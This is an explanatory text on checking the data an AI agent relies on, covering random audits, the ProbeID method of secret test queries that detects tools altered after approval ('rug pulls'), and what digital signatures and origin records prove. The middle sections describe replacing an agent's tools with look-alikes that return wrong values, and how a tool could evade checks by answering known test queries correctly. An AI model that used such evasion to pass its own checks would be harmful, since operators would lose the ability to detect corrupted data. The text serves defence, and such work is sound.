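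The clerk must not be able to predict the sample. If the auditor always checks the 60 largest orders, or always visits on the first Monday of the month, the clerk can keep those records clean. The auditor also needs separate evidence, such as a phone call to the store's manager.

The distributor can also test the feed with orders whose true size it knows. A store manager could order 37 units of a product and tell only the auditor, who then checks whether the feed shows 37. If the clerk alters a random 5% of orders and can't recognise the tests, the auditor is as likely to catch him with 60 test orders as with 60 audits.

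### Tools that change after approval

Language-model agents can use secret test queries to check their tools. Many agents choose tools from public registries by reading the tools' descriptions. A publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description, which security researchers call a "rug pull". An agent that had already approved the tool would then receive false data from a source it trusts.

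*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a tool still answers as it did when an operator approved it. At approval, ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test queries and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection of the queries and compares the new answers with the stored ones, after removing details such as timestamps that change every time. It scores each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and refuses the tool if the average score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.06 when ProbeID uses all 512 queries and the tool always answers consistently.

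Researchers tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks that used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The attack replaced the original tools with modified versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. The researchers also sent each call to the original tool to see which values were false.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
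|---|---|---|
| Corrupted calls | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with corrupted data | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Refused calls | 0 | 102 |

The totals exclude calls that the researchers couldn't check, including the refused ones. Two repetitions gave similar results. ProbeID refused none of the original tools in a separate run without an attack. The benchmark's own success measure was perfect with and without corrupted data, so an operator who relied on it would have missed the attack.

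All 20 corrupted calls that got through came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. The test queries referred to matrices that nobody had created, so the original and the modified tool both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts batches of measurements. ProbeID could generate only seven different queries for it, and none used a conversion that the attacker had changed. Repeating the same queries wouldn't have helped with either tool. The operator would need better queries, such as one that creates a matrix and then requests its determinant.

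The number of queries ProbeID needed depended on how it compared answers. A false unit conversion changes only one of several fields in an answer, so the average mismatch score stays low and reliable detection takes many queries. When the researchers instead counted any difference as a complete mismatch, 32 queries per tool left 22 corrupted calls and took about 8,400 queries in total, compared with about 126,000 for the original method. They picked this setting after seeing earlier results, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also suits only tools with stable answers, which excludes a weather tool whose readings change from hour to hour.

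Secrecy mattered because a dishonest tool can answer test queries correctly and lie the rest of the time. Suppose it gives the right answer to a share ρ of possible queries. If it knows the test queries in advance, it can include all of them in that share and is never caught. Against m secret random queries, it escapes only if all of them fall within the share, so the chance of detection is

1 − ρ^m.

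This is the audit formula with q = 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.9 and m = 16, the formula gives 81%. In a test where ProbeID had to choose between the original tool and such an imitation, it identified the original in 84% of trials and declined to choose in the rest. With ρ = 0.99, it identified the original in only 14% of trials.

In the agent test, ProbeID sent all its stored queries at every check. A malicious tool could record them and return correct answers whenever they recur, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to stop such an attacker. An operator could keep some queries in reserve, but each one becomes less useful once the tool has received it. The queries must also be harmless, so testing a tool that deletes files, for instance, requires an isolated copy.

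### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a value on its way to the agent. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single digit, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message.

If each store signs its orders before sending them, the clerk in the original example can't change 1,000 to 1,500 in the distributor's system without invalidating the signature. But if the distributor's system adds the signatures after the orders arrive, he can change an order before the system signs it. A stolen key would also let him sign any order he liked.

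Old messages keep their valid signatures, so signing alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying them. Each order needs a date or a serial number inside the signed text. Serial numbers also reveal missing orders and files sent twice. The agent should add up the signed orders itself, because no store has signed a total calculated by the ordering system.

Signatures don't show that a value is true. The frozen sensors on flight 888T could have validly signed every reading. A store manager can sign an order for goods the store doesn't need. Eisenberg's trades at Mango Markets were real, so signed reports of the prices would have been authentic too.

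A record of origin lists where a value came from and which programs changed it. It can show that two seemingly independent feeds copy the same database. After an error, it helps the operator find every purchase based on the wrong value. The record needs its own signatures, or an attacker could rewrite it. Even a complete and accurate record shows only how a value reached the agent, and the value may have been wrong from the start.

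Records of a tool's version have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues repeated the same queries to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and seven changed their answers although their recorded version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with new data. Another three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because the version number didn't fix which supporting software they used. The seventh, which recommends documentation pages, drifted until its answers no longer matched the originals at all. The researchers found no sign of malice, but an agent that checked only the version would have missed all seven changes.

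Signatures also make random audits harder to evade. If the agent stores every signed order before the auditor draws the sample, a manager who signed a false order can't replace it with a correct one after learning that the auditor will check it.
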